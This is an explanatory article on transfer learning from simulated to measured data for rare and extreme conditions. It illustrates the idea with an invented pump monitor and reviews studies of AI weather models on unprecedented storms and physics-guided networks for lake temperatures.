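# Transfer learning from simulated to measured data for rare and extreme operating conditions

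## Coverage holes, simulated data and transfer learning

Transfer learning from simulated to measured data is a family of methods for training machine-learning models to work in conditions that sensors have rarely or never recorded. Engineers simulate those conditions with a physics code or an image renderer, train a model on the output, then apply what it has learned to data from the real system. Researchers have tried this on storms, fusion experiments, bearings, batteries and runway detection, among other problems. In all of these, ordinary operation produces plenty of data, but the conditions that matter most produce very little.

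To introduce the vocabulary, we use an invented example of a pump that moves liquid through a chemical plant. Once a minute, sensors log its vibration, pressure, flow, motor current and temperature. A monitoring model uses these readings to diagnose the pump as healthy or as having one of several faults. All the logged readings come from liquid between 20 and 60 °C, but if the cooling fails, the liquid can reach 120 °C, and the model must still work then.

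The log is measured data, which sensors record on the real system or on a physical test rig. The monitor's operational design domain, the stated set of conditions under which it has to work, is 20 to 120 °C. The range from 60 to 120 °C is a coverage hole, a region of operating conditions in which the system may have to work but for which the training set has few or no measured examples. Simulated data are calculated. A simulator of the pump solves equations for heat, flow and shaft motion, and can produce readings for 110 °C as easily as for 40 °C.

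Those readings will not be quite right. Say the simulator gives a vibration of 3.0 mm/s at 60 °C and the sensor on the real pump shows 3.2. The difference between what a simulator produces and what sensors record under the same conditions is the simulation-to-measurement gap. Roboticists and car makers mostly call it the reality gap; *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) uses the term broadly enough to take in whole scenes and behaviours as well as sensor readings. Written as a function of the operating condition x, the gap becomes the discrepancy:

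δ(x) = measured value at x − simulated value at x

At 60 °C, δ is 0.2 mm/s. Its value at 110 °C is unknown because nobody has taken the necessary measurement.

### When training data are safety-related

If a monitor wrongly reports that a pump at 110 °C is healthy, people may keep working next to a seal that is about to fail. Training data are safety-related when errors by a model trained on them can cause harm. The *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network of safety engineers, regulators and academics, points out that data do not cause or prevent harm by themselves. But mistakes in data have contributed to accidents when safety-related systems used them. In these accidents, aircraft have crashed while trying to take off from the wrong runway, ships have run aground, and patients have received more radiation than their doctors planned.

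The guidance lists completeness among the properties that safety may depend on, and defines it as having every necessary element. Anyone who claims conformance must assess the impact of missing data. Every row in the pump's log could be correct and the log would still be incomplete, because a whole range of temperatures is missing. Guidance from the University of York applies the same idea to machine learning. The training data have to cover all operating scenarios in the defined operating environment well enough for the trained algorithm to meet its safety requirements.

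### Why the holes persist

Fault data are scarce because designers and operators work hard to prevent faults. Fink (2021), in *Domain adaptation and hybrid algorithms for intelligent maintenance systems*, adds that faults and operating conditions vary so much that learning the pattern of every possible fault is often impossible. Even healthy data can be incomplete, since a log from a limited period may not represent the whole operating range. For example, a monitor installed in October has no data on summer conditions until the following year.

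Heating a pump on a test rig until its seal fails destroys the pump and sometimes endangers people nearby. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes data on rare and dangerous states as costly and sometimes unsafe to collect on real hardware, whereas a simulation can create and replay those states on demand.

*From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (Fink, Nejjar and colleagues, 2025), a review of machine learning for equipment maintenance, notes that some locations are inaccessible or too harsh for a sensor to survive, and that fitting new sensors to an existing machine can mean halting production. Existing sensors also fail, and heat that can damage a pump can also damage the instruments bolted to it.

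A longer log probably won't cover every operating condition. Suppose the invented pump is logged once a minute for five years, giving about 2.6 million readings. The cooling fails once in that time, and the liquid spends an hour above 60 °C before someone shuts the pump down. That hour adds 60 readings, roughly 0.002% of the total, all from one event that probably stopped well short of 120 °C. Another five years might add 60 more. Training minimises the model's average error, which depends almost entirely on the 2.6 million or so ordinary readings.

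The same imbalance makes accuracy, the usual measure of success, misleading. A monitor that always reported "normal" would be right more than 99.99% of the time on this log. In *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025) use cases from drug-safety monitoring to illustrate that a model can have high apparent accuracy but little practical value when the target event is rare.

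### Unmeasured conditions and unmeasured quantities

So far, the hole in the pump's data has been a range of temperatures at which nobody took measurements. Data can also have holes under ordinary conditions, when no sensor records the quantity of interest. For example, the temperature of the windings in the pump's electric motor determines how fast the insulation ages, but the windings sit deep inside the machine and the log doesn't include their temperature.

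Models that estimate such a quantity from available readings are called soft sensors or virtual sensors. Fink and colleagues give winding temperature as one application. Similarly, battery management systems estimate the state of charge from voltage, current and temperature, and bridge engineers infer strain at points without gauges.

The distinction affects what simulation has to supply. At 110 °C, the pump's log contains neither the model's input readings nor the diagnosis it should output, so simulation must supply both. For the windings at 40 °C, the inputs are plentiful and only the winding temperature is missing, so a simulator that computes it alongside current and vibration can supply it. The result is also easier to check, because a laboratory can take one motor apart, attach a temperature probe to the winding, and compare. Checking simulated data for an unmeasured condition requires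 creating that condition.

A cooling failure combines the two problems, because the winding temperature matters most when the whole machine is far outside its usual range. Physics-based soft sensors are also weakest under these conditions. Fink and colleagues observe that these sensors typically assume steady operation and lose accuracy during transients and unexpected conditions.

### Inside the simulated data, outside the measured data

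A model interpolates when its training examples surround the condition it is predicting for, and extrapolates when that condition lies beyond them. The boundary is easy to see when temperature is the only variable. For the pump, a prediction at 45 °C is interpolation and one at 95 °C is extrapolation.

Extrapolation is harder to recognize with two variables. If operators always raise the flow as the liquid warms, the log might cover 20 to 60 °C and 10 to 100 litres a minute but contain no readings of warm liquid at low flow. A reading at 55 °C and 15 litres a minute would fall within both ranges but still require extrapolation, because the log has nothing near that combination. Checking each variable separately would miss this hole, and real systems have many more than two variables.

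If the engineers simulate the pump from 20 to 130 °C at every flow rate, a condition of 95 °C lies outside the measured data but inside the simulated data. A model trained on both has simulated points on either side of 95 °C, so it no longer has to extrapolate, which neural networks do unreliably. Avoiding extrapolation is the main appeal of simulation for extreme conditions.

Training on simulated data still involves extrapolation, but the simulator now does it instead of the model. If the liquid starts to boil at 90 °C in part of the pump and the simulator's equations omit boiling, the model will learn a smooth curve without it. The model may then fit the simulated data at 95 °C almost perfectly while its predictions for the real pump are badly wrong.

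### Three ways to combine the data

Transfer learning, in the wide sense, means using what a model learned from one body of data to improve its performance on another. Fink and colleagues sort the methods for simulated and measured data into three groups. (They keep the name "transfer learning" for pretraining and fine-tuning alone, as many engineers do.)

Mixing puts both kinds of data into one training set:

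1. Simulate the pump across its operational design domain, both healthy and faulty, and label each run with its condition.
2. Add the labelled measured data, and choose how much weight each source gets.
3. Train one model on everything at once.

Training then minimises a weighted sum, w × (error on measured data) + (1 − w) × (error on simulated data), with w between 0 and 1. Mixing needs a good simulator because it does nothing to reduce the gap between simulated and measured data. Between 20 and 60 °C, the measured examples can pull the model away from the simulator's mistakes. Above 60 °C, all the examples are simulated, whatever the value of w.

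Transfer learning from simulated to measured data can work well. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a systematic review, describes a bearing study in which combining simulated fault samples with scarce measured ones gave more accurate diagnoses than using either alone. However, Fink and colleagues report that realistic models of how machines degrade are scarce, so most studies simulate only healthy machines in under-represented operating conditions and still lack fault data. One workaround is to add simulated anomalies to measured signals from healthy machines, which keeps the real operating conditions in the data.

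Pretraining and fine-tuning use the two sources one after the other:

1. Train the model on plentiful simulated data.
2. Keep the resulting weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as the starting point.
3. Continue training on the scarce measured data, usually in smaller steps.

Fine-tuning needs labels for the measured data, but not many. In *Bridging the Gap Between Simulated and Real Network Data Using Transfer Learning* (2025), a study of computer network models, transfer from simulation reduced the error on replayed internet traffic by 48% with 50 recorded scenarios and by 37% with 10. The worry for the pump is that the measured data come only from 20 to 60 °C. Fine-tuning on them corrects the model in that range, but it can also cause forgetting, the loss of what the model learned about hotter liquid in pretraining.

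Domain adaptation trains the model so that simulated and measured data look alike to it:

1. Collect labelled simulated data and measured data, which may have no labels.
2. Train the model to diagnose the simulated examples correctly, and at the same time penalise it for any difference between its internal representations of the two sources, for which several mathematical measures exist.
3. Use the same model to diagnose measured data.

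The method is attractive because it needs no labels for the measured data. But it still needs measured readings, and they should come from conditions comparable to the simulated ones. If the simulated set is full of hot, failing pumps and the measured set holds only cool, healthy ones, making the two look alike may erase the difference the monitor is supposed to detect.

All three methods are harder to apply when gradual and abrupt shifts in the data occur together. *Transferability and Generalization*, a page by researchers at EPFL in Lausanne, distinguishes gradual shifts, such as a change of temperature or load, from abrupt ones, such as the step from simulation to the real world. A pump monitor faces both during its first cooling failure. The measured data show how simulation differs from reality only at ordinary temperatures, so we can only assume that what the monitor learns from them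 still applies at 110 °C.

The best method seems to depend on the problem. *Physical AI* reports a controlled study of a robot pushing objects, in which training on a mixture of simulated and measured data worked better than pretraining on simulated data and then fine-tuning on measured data. Adding simulated data raised the success rate two- to sevenfold when measured data were scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the amount of measured data also increased. The monograph notes that such comparisons involve single tasks and modest datasets. Engineers can also combine methods. The bearing monitor in *Digital Twin-Driven Adaptive Sim-to-Real Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pretrains on simulated vibration, aligns the simulated features with the measured ones, and then fine-tunes on measured healthy examples and a mix of measured and simulated faulty ones.

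How large a gap each method can tolerate is an open question; Fink and colleagues found few systematic studies of it.

### Where the gap comes from

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the ways simulated robots differ from real ones. Most of these differences also occur with other machines. The table applies five of them to the invented pump.

| Source of the gap | In the pump | Why data from 20 to 60 °C may not reveal it |
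|---|---|---|
| Simplified physics | The simulator treats the shaft as perfectly rigid and leaves out boiling | Both simplifications do little harm in cool liquid |
| Wrong parameters | The value for friction in the seal comes from a datasheet | Two wrong values can cancel each other over a narrow range |
| Numerical error | The simulator advances in time steps too long to follow a pressure surge | Ordinary running has few sudden surges |
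| Sensor noise | The simulator adds the same random scatter to every reading | A real sensor's scatter may grow with heat |
| Unmodelled wear | The simulated bearing stays new forever | A log of a few months contains little wear |

Engineers can calibrate a simulator by adjusting its parameters until it reproduces the measurements. *Physical AI* notes that calibration can fix parameter errors but not structural ones such as missing physics, so no seal friction setting will add boiling to a simulator that doesn't model it. Calibration can even hide a structural error, because a parameter tuned under one set of conditions may compensate for an error elsewhere in the model and then make the predictions wrong under other conditions.

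*FactoryNet* (2026), a large dataset of industrial sensor recordings, includes an experiment on robot arms. Models trained on simulated data could recognise which phase of a task a real arm was in, with 67% to 76% of the accuracy of models trained on measured data. But uncalibrated simulation gave no detectable fault signal on the real arms in any set-up tested, and aligning the simulated and measured features did not help. Calibration recovered one fault on one arm, but it required measured episodes of that same fault, which are missing in a coverage hole.

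The size of the gap between simulation and reality is easy to misjudge. Aljalbout and colleagues define the gap in a robot's dynamics as an average over the states and actions that occur in the real world, which gives almost no weight to a condition that almost never occurs. A pump simulator could therefore have a very small average gap and still be useless at 110 °C. They also stress that transfer does not require a perfect simulator, since a controller that is robust to the remaining differences can still succeed.

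### Measured extremes as the test

The choice of test data therefore matters as much as the method. *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (2025) describes a monitor for a real centrifugal pump in a petrochemical plant, with the same five kinds of sensor as the invented one. The researchers trained on 75% of the data and tested on the rest, and their best model scored 100%. The labels came largely from thresholds on the same readings that went into the model, which makes the score less surprising. More importantly, the test data came from the same operating record as the training data, so a perfect score is good evidence about ordinary days at that plant but little evidence about conditions outside the record.

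Testing on fresh simulated data has a different flaw, because if the simulator leaves out boiling, the test will too, and the model will pass no matter how many hot pumps are simulated. Measurements already used to calibrate the simulator are not much better as test data because, as *Physical AI* notes, they cannot also show that the calibration is accurate.

A withheld-extreme test is more informative. Researchers leave measurements from extreme conditions out of the training data, then test the model on them. For the pump, they could train on simulation plus the measurements below 50 °C and test on those between 50 and 60 °C. Success would show that the method can work 10 degrees past the measured data, but the coverage hole extends 60 degrees past it. The risk that remains in the hole after simulation, adaptation and testing is the residual risk. For each application, it therefore matters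 whether researchers tested the model on measured extremes, and how far out those extremes lay, or only on ordinary measurements or more simulation.

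## Weather models and storms stronger than any in their training data

The weather record is long enough that researchers can deliberately leave a range of conditions out of the training data and test how a model handles them. Climate scientists call a weather event a gray swan if it is physically possible but so rare that the historical record contains no example. For a machine-learning model, the equivalent is an event stronger than any in its training data.

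An AI weather model is a neural network that takes in the state of the global atmosphere (such as winds, temperatures and pressures) and predicts the state six or twelve hours later. It then feeds each prediction back in as the next input until the forecast reaches ten days or more. Conventional models solve physical equations instead. The neural networks run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster and are often more accurate on average, but most have no physics written into them, so they learn how hurricanes behave only from the storms in their training data.

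The training data come mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, or reanalysis, by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The centre runs a physics-based weather model over past decades and keeps adjusting it to fit the observations from each date. The result has a value for every point on a global grid, including places with no instruments. Reanalysis therefore combines measured and simulated data, so a model that matches ERA5 has only partly been checked against measurements.

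### Removing the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained an AI weather model, FourCastNet, from scratch on data without strong tropical cyclones, the family of storms that includes hurricanes and typhoons. They measured a storm's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level, which falls as the storm gets stronger. From the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, they deleted every global snapshot in which this pressure was below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all the storms in Categories 3 to 5, the top three of the five hurricane categories.

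A model might do worse simply because it has less data. To control for this, the researchers trained another version on a dataset of the same size, in which they had deleted snapshots at random but kept every strong storm. They trained five copies of each version from different random starting weights.

The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that the researchers treated as Category 5 because their pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They started each forecast from 51 slightly different initial conditions, and each version made 5,100 forecasts from each of two stages in the storms' growth.

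Hurricane Lee, in 2023, is a typical case. Its winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all forecasts from the full-data and control versions had the pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The version trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken, then slowly regain strength, with the pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. This forecast described a moderate Category 3 storm and contained no sign that it was wrong.

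The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecast began while a storm was still weak, the version trained without strong storms had some skill for about a day. Then, as the real storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, the forecast storm almost stopped strengthening. When the forecast began after the pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, this version predicted that the storm would weaken, back towards the range in the training data. None of its forecasts reached the lowest pressures in ERA5. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

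The usual accuracy scores did not reveal the problem. All three versions did about equally well on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 storms. The version trained without strong storms also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the version trained on the full data.

### Strong storms from another ocean

The researchers also removed strong storms from one ocean basin at a time. The western Pacific accounted for about 51% of the snapshots deleted in the main experiment, and the North Atlantic for about 9%. The results were much better this time. Each version forecast strengthening for every Category 5 storm in the basin whose strong storms had been removed from its training data, and many of the forecast pressures were well below 970 hPa. The version without strong Pacific storms did about as well as the full-data version on 3 of the 13 western Pacific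 storms. It was weaker on the rest, possibly because its training data contained fewer intense storms overall.

Even with every strong tropical storm removed, the training data contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but their low pressure alone was not enough to help the model predict strong tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses in rising moist air. The two types also differ in how wind relates to pressure. The training data therefore included pressures of 970 hPa elsewhere on the globe, but not the combination of conditions in a strong tropical cyclone.

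This is encouraging for simulation, since a model might learn about real storms from simulated ones, as it learned about Atlantic storms from Pacific ones. However, the Pacific and Atlantic storms both came from ERA5, so the model did not have to transfer from simulated to measured data.

Another possible remedy is to build more physics into the network. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds circling a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy the gradient-wind balance:

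g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the speed of the circling wind, g is gravitational acceleration and f accounts for the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance. Forecasts from the full-data version and the version without strong storms violate it to a similar degree within about 200 km of the centre. The full-data version still forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, so the missing balance probably doesn't explain the other version's failure, and enforcing it might not help.

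FourCastNet is an early model that takes relatively little compute to train, which is why Sun and colleagues could train 25 copies. They expect newer models to have the same weakness because those models learn in much the same way, but they did not test any.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Real weather provides a less controlled test of several newer models. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, searched ERA5 for every time in 2018 and 2020 when a place broke its 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. For 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They counted each grid cell and time separately, so a single heatwave can contribute many records.

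Over all the weather of 2020, the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly had smaller errors than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate at almost every forecast length, and its advantage was greatest in short forecasts. The AI models made hot records too cool and cold records too warm, and they forecast too few records overall. Their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the local extreme. HRES also tended to underestimate heat and wind records, but much less.

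The researchers ran a second comparison on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, because selecting events that turned out extreme can favour models that forecast extremes too often. HRES still outperformed the AI models. The researchers had scored the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's own operational analysis, a similar blend of model and observations. The ranking did not change when they scored HRES and operational versions of two AI models against that same analysis.

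### Why Dubai's rainfall was easier

The rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024 is evidence that AI weather models can forecast rain heavier than any in their training data for that location. In ERA5, 12-hour rainfall averaged over a 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 mm, while the highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, both forecast a peak above 50 mm five days ahead. FuXi got the timing right but forecast only about 25 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event quite accurately, so this case isn't evidence that AI models forecast local records better than physics-based ones.

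The researchers call the event a regional gray swan because it was unprecedented for Dubai, but the training data contained similar storms elsewhere with as much rain or more. A global gray swan would be stronger than any similar event anywhere in the training data. A model could forecast a local record by extrapolating from weaker local events or by translocation, the researchers' term for applying what it learned from stronger events in other places.

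To test whether GraphCast was extrapolating from local events or drawing on similar storms elsewhere, researchers fine-tuned it on ten years of altered ERA5 data. They capped rainfall at 30 mm in 12 hours in similar storms outside the Dubai area and left Dubai's own data unchanged. The cap should have made little difference if GraphCast had been extrapolating from local events, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm. It still predicted the pattern of winds and pressure correctly, and its average accuracy over 72 other forecasts hardly changed.

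This is good evidence that rainfall elsewhere shaped the Dubai forecast. It is harder to interpret than the cyclone experiment, though, because capping removes examples of heavy rain and also trains the model to predict at most 30 mm from such storms. The result also shows that brief fine-tuning can damage forecasts of an extreme without harming average scores, a danger related to forgetting.

Having stronger examples in the training data does not guarantee a good forecast either. GraphCast's training data included a storm of this type with 126 mm in 12 hours, yet its five-day forecasts for the five wettest in 2020 to 2023 peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, when the storms reached roughly 90 to 100 mm. Some of this shortfall comes from smoothing. Neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine ones, and common training objectives penalise a slightly misplaced sharp peak twice, once where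 the rain fell and once where it was forecast, so a blurred forecast can score better. FuXi's Dubai forecasts show this effect, peaking at 44 mm one day ahead but at only about 25 mm five days ahead. Adding simulated extremes to the training data would not by itself fix the blurring.

Zhang and colleagues found that AI models systematically underestimated record-breaking weather, which is hard to reconcile fully with the findings on Dubai. Many local records must be unremarkable in some other region, so translocation should help models predict them. Dubai may have been an unusually favourable case because many similar storms had occurred elsewhere, and smoothing could explain part of the underestimation. Sorting the records into regional and global gray swans would help separate these explanations.

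Zhang and colleagues excluded ERA5's rainfall because of its large regional biases. The Dubai researchers used it, but they acknowledge that ERA5 does not directly take in the relevant rainfall observations and say they are testing the models within ERA5's version of the weather. The 60 mm peak is therefore closer to simulated data than to a rain gauge reading.

### Better paths, weak winds

Newer models give a probabilistic forecast, which is a set of possible outcomes instead of a single one. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. It compared their forecasts with ECMWF's ensemble, which is produced by running a physics-based model many times from slightly different starting conditions.

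The AI models were better at predicting where storms would go. The best of them, FGN, gave the observed positions more probability than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that the researchers could score. GenCast did so for 78%. For the earlier storms, the shares were 68% for a different version of GenCast and 58% for FourCastNet 3. FGN was also better at placing the regions of strongest wind, and the AI models reproduced the tendency of winds to strengthen as pressure falls.

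Predicted peak winds were still too weak, especially in short- and medium-range forecasts. In 2025 the ensembles from both AI models were also too narrow, so the outcome fell outside their range too often.

These results are compatible with the removed-cyclone experiment. A storm's path depends largely on the winds around it, which are not rare even when the storm is, so FourCastNet could follow the paths of Category 5 storms without training on any strong ones. However, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on cyclone tracks overall but did poorly on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

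Chalumeau and colleagues also did not choose storms stronger than those in the training data for their evaluation, although every storm reached hurricane strength at some point. Their results show that AI models can do well on rare weather, but not that they can do well on weather absent from their training data.

The developers of FGN and the 2025 version of GenCast pretrained them on ERA5, in which the strongest cyclone winds are too weak, and then fine-tuned them on ECMWF's operational analysis, in which the winds are stronger. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the cyclone intensities in the models' forecasts remained close to ERA5's, but they note that this does not prove that pretraining caused the weak winds. If pretraining was the cause, errors learned from a simulator could also survive fine-tuning.

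Better data on real storms can reduce the problem. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained a model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on ECMWF data and records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones from the IBTrACS archive. On storms from 2023 to 2025, it predicted wind strength more accurately than a specialised high-resolution hurricane model. Part of the earlier weakness therefore came from coarse training data that never contained the true peak winds. But the researchers split the training and test storms by year, not by strength, so the result does not show how the model would perform on a storm stronger than any in the archive.

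### Pretraining on simulated climate

Simulation can supply far more weather than the record contains. This is useful for forecasts several weeks ahead, because 40 years of reanalysis contain only about 520 separate four-week periods, and a large neural network can easily overfit to so few. Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Distillation*, used one AI model, the teacher, to generate training data for another, the student:

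1. Take a teacher trained on reanalysis. They used DLESyM, an AI model of the atmosphere and ocean that moves forward in short steps and can simulate decades of weather.
2. Start 200 simulations from different dates and run each for 90 years, giving 18,000 simulated years. About 14% of the runs became unstable, and discarding them left roughly 15,000 years.
3. Train the student to jump straight from four days of weather to a distant target, such as the average for a week about four weeks later. The student gives a range of possible outcomes, and its single jump replaces more than a hundred steps by the teacher.
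4. Fine-tune the student on ERA5, so that it adjusts to the differences between the teacher's climate and the real one.

Generating the simulated climate took four hours on 96 graphics processors. The fine-tuned student's forecasts were about as skilful as those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Pretraining on simulated data gave better results than training on ERA5 alone. A much simpler statistical model, trained on a mixture of simulated data and ERA5, also matched the ensemble.

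The gains are in average skill at forecasting weeks ahead, not in forecasting extremes. A weekly average also flattens the peak of a storm that lasts 12 hours. The study is strong evidence that pretraining on simulated data can improve forecasts of real weather, but it provides little evidence on whether pretraining can make up for a lack of data on extremes.

The teacher model, DLESyM, was trained on the same few decades of reanalysis as other AI models. Martin and colleagues see this as an advantage because the student does not inherit the biases of a physics-based climate model, but it could be a drawback for unprecedented storms. Sun and colleagues warn that long simulations by AI models may contain no reliable information about events stronger than those in the original training data. Fifteen thousand years of simulated weather from such a teacher would provide many more examples resembling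 the record, but the strongest storms might all be too weak. Fine-tuning on ERA5 could not correct that, since ERA5 contains no stronger storms.

### Generating storms that nobody has observed

Other methods target extremes directly. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) alter real storms using a differentiable weather model. They define a loss that falls as the forecast approaches the outcome they want, then use derivatives calculated through the model to adjust the initial conditions in many small steps that reduce the loss.

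Hakim and Agrawal's main example is Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. Small changes to its initial conditions produced a storm with a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012. The altered storm's lowest pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. The method produced similar storms from four other Atlantic hurricanes. They suggest that one use for such storms is as synthetic training data, but making a plausible storm does not show that a model trained on it would forecast real storms better.

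Rare-event sampling instead looks for extremes that a physics-based model can produce, without steering it towards one chosen outcome. Researchers run many simulations, estimate which ones are heading towards an extreme, and use their computing time to run copies of those. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) combines this method with an AI model that is much faster than the climate model. The AI model can help researchers decide which simulations to continue, while the physics-based model produces the weather. This arrangement is sensible because HRES, which is physics-based, did much better than AI models on record-breaking weather, although physics-based models can also be wrong about extremes.

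Generated storms must also be consistent with the rest of the atmosphere. Each training example for a global model is a snapshot of the whole planet, and Sun and colleagues caution that inserting an artificial cyclone into one could lead to unphysical predictions. Rare-event sampling with a global model avoids this problem because the storm and its surroundings develop together.

Researchers could test this by extending the removed-cyclone experiment. They would add simulated Category 5 storms to the training set that lacks strong ones, retrain FourCastNet, and test it on the same 20 storms. The existing versions, one trained without strong storms and one trained with real ones, would serve as baselines. In 2025, Sun and colleagues proposed adding synthetic storms, and the Dubai study still describes retraining on generated extremes as a promising approach but doesn't report a trial. Even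 a successful trial would need to be checked against observed storms in IBTrACS, because ERA5 comes partly from a physics-based model and may share some of the simulator's errors.

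## Lake temperatures in conditions withheld from training

Researchers have pretrained a network on simulated lake temperatures, fine-tuned it on measured ones, and tested it on measurements outside the range of the measured training data. This kind of test is still missing for storms. Errors in predicted lake temperature put nobody in immediate danger, but water temperature affects which fish survive and how often harmful algae bloom.

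Lakes suit this kind of test because weather records are continuous but water temperature measurements are patchy. Fewer than 1% of the lakes the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) studied have 100 or more days of temperature measurements. A simulator can use the weather record to calculate a lake's temperature on days when nobody measured it.

Researchers at the University of Minnesota, the USGS and other institutions developed the method, called process-guided deep learning. It combines a physics-based simulator, a neural network and a penalty for violating conservation of energy.

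### The simulator, the network and the heat budget

The simulator is the General Lake Model. It treats a lake as a stack of horizontal layers and calculates how sunlight warms each one, how the layers mix, and how much heat the surface loses through evaporation and radiation. Its parameters include water clarity and shelter from the wind. Researchers can calibrate these for a particular lake or leave them at default values.

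Stratification is the hardest part to simulate. In summer, a warm layer floats on cold, denser water, and the temperature drops sharply between them. If the simulator puts that drop a few metres too high or too low, its temperatures at those depths can be several degrees wrong.

The network is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads the weather one day at a time and predicts the water temperature at a given depth. It needs a memory because a lake in June still holds heat from May. Each day, it updates the memory as follows:

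new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate memory

The network calculates the candidate memory from the day's weather and its previous state. The two gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old information the network keeps and how much new information it adds.

An LSTM can fit measured temperatures well and still predict a lake that warms without receiving any heat. Jia, Willard and colleagues (2020), in *Physics-Guided Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, discouraged this by adding a second term to the training loss:

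loss = temperature error + λ × average of max(0, |ΔU − (F_in − F_out)| − τ)

ΔU is the daily change in the lake's total heat, calculated from the predicted temperatures at all depths. F_in and F_out are the heat flowing in and out through the surface. If the two sides of the budget differ by more than the tolerance τ, the network incurs a penalty weighted by λ. The researchers set τ to 24 W/m², the largest daily imbalance in the simulator's output, because the formula leaves out small flows such as heat from the sediment. They ignored days with ice, when the heat budget works very differently.

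The penalty requires weather data but no measured water temperatures, so it can apply on days without measurements. Because U adds up heat over all depths, a prediction can satisfy the penalty even with heat in the wrong layers. An earlier version of the work, *Physics Guided RNNs for Modeling Dynamical Systems* (Jia, Willard and colleagues, 2018), added another penalty for predicting denser water above lighter water. On one day in May 2002, the network with only the heat penalty still made this mistake at depths of 9 to 12 metres, and adding the second penalty corrected it.

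The researchers ran the simulator with default parameters on the recorded weather to produce temperatures for every day and depth. They pretrained the network on these simulated temperatures, then fine-tuned it on measured temperatures, applying the heat penalty in both stages.

### What 16 measurements can do

Jia and colleagues tested the method on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, which is 25 metres deep and one of the world's most thoroughly studied lakes. They had 8,037 temperature measurements for training and 5,121 for testing. To imitate a poorly monitored lake, they discarded most of the training measurements at random, and repeated each test ten times. The table gives the root-mean-square error in °C, a kind of average that counts large errors more heavily.

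| Model | No measurements | 16 | About 160 | About 1,600 | All 8,037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, calibrated on the same measurements | 2.95 | 2.62 | 2.42 | 2.32 | 1.84 |
| Network alone | – | 4.62 | 2.31 | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| Network with heat penalty | – | 4.11 | 2.15 | 1.49 | 1.47 |
| Network with heat penalty and pretraining | 2.46 | 2.06 | 1.59 | 1.40 | 1.38 |

With 16 readings (0.2% of the training measurements), the pretrained network had an error of 2.06 °C. This was half the error of the same network without pretraining, and slightly less than that network's error with ten times as many measurements. It was also about a fifth less than the error of the simulator calibrated on the same 16 readings. With all the measurements, pretraining made much less difference.

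The uncalibrated simulator had a large bias 10 metres down, near the summer thermocline. After pretraining, the network had roughly the same bias, as expected, because it had learned to imitate the simulator. Fine-tuning on about 160 measurements removed most of it. So few were probably enough because the network already followed the rise and fall of temperature through the year, and fine-tuning mainly had to correct the level of its predictions.

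In the terms used for the pump, the discrepancy δ(x) at that depth was simple enough to estimate from a few points. The same correction will work in a hotter year only if the discrepancy at that depth stays about the same, and it might not, since stratification depends on the weather.

Even before fine-tuning, the pretrained network was more accurate than the simulator it had learned from, with an error of 2.46 °C compared with 2.95 °C. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's layers, which split and merge as conditions change, producing spurious jumps in temperature at depth. The network could not fully reproduce these jumps and predicted a smoother curve that was closer to the real lake's temperatures. The smoothing helped here because it mostly removed error. For a rare event, smoothing might remove the event itself, as with the blurred rainfall peaks in the Dubai forecasts.

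With all the measurements, the pretrained network was more accurate than the calibrated simulator in summer and autumn overall, but less accurate in winter and in the top 6 metres. The warmest water is at the surface, so the overall score partly hides the network's lower accuracy where the highest temperatures occur. The researchers say that a separate network for shallow water would come close to the calibrated simulator's accuracy.

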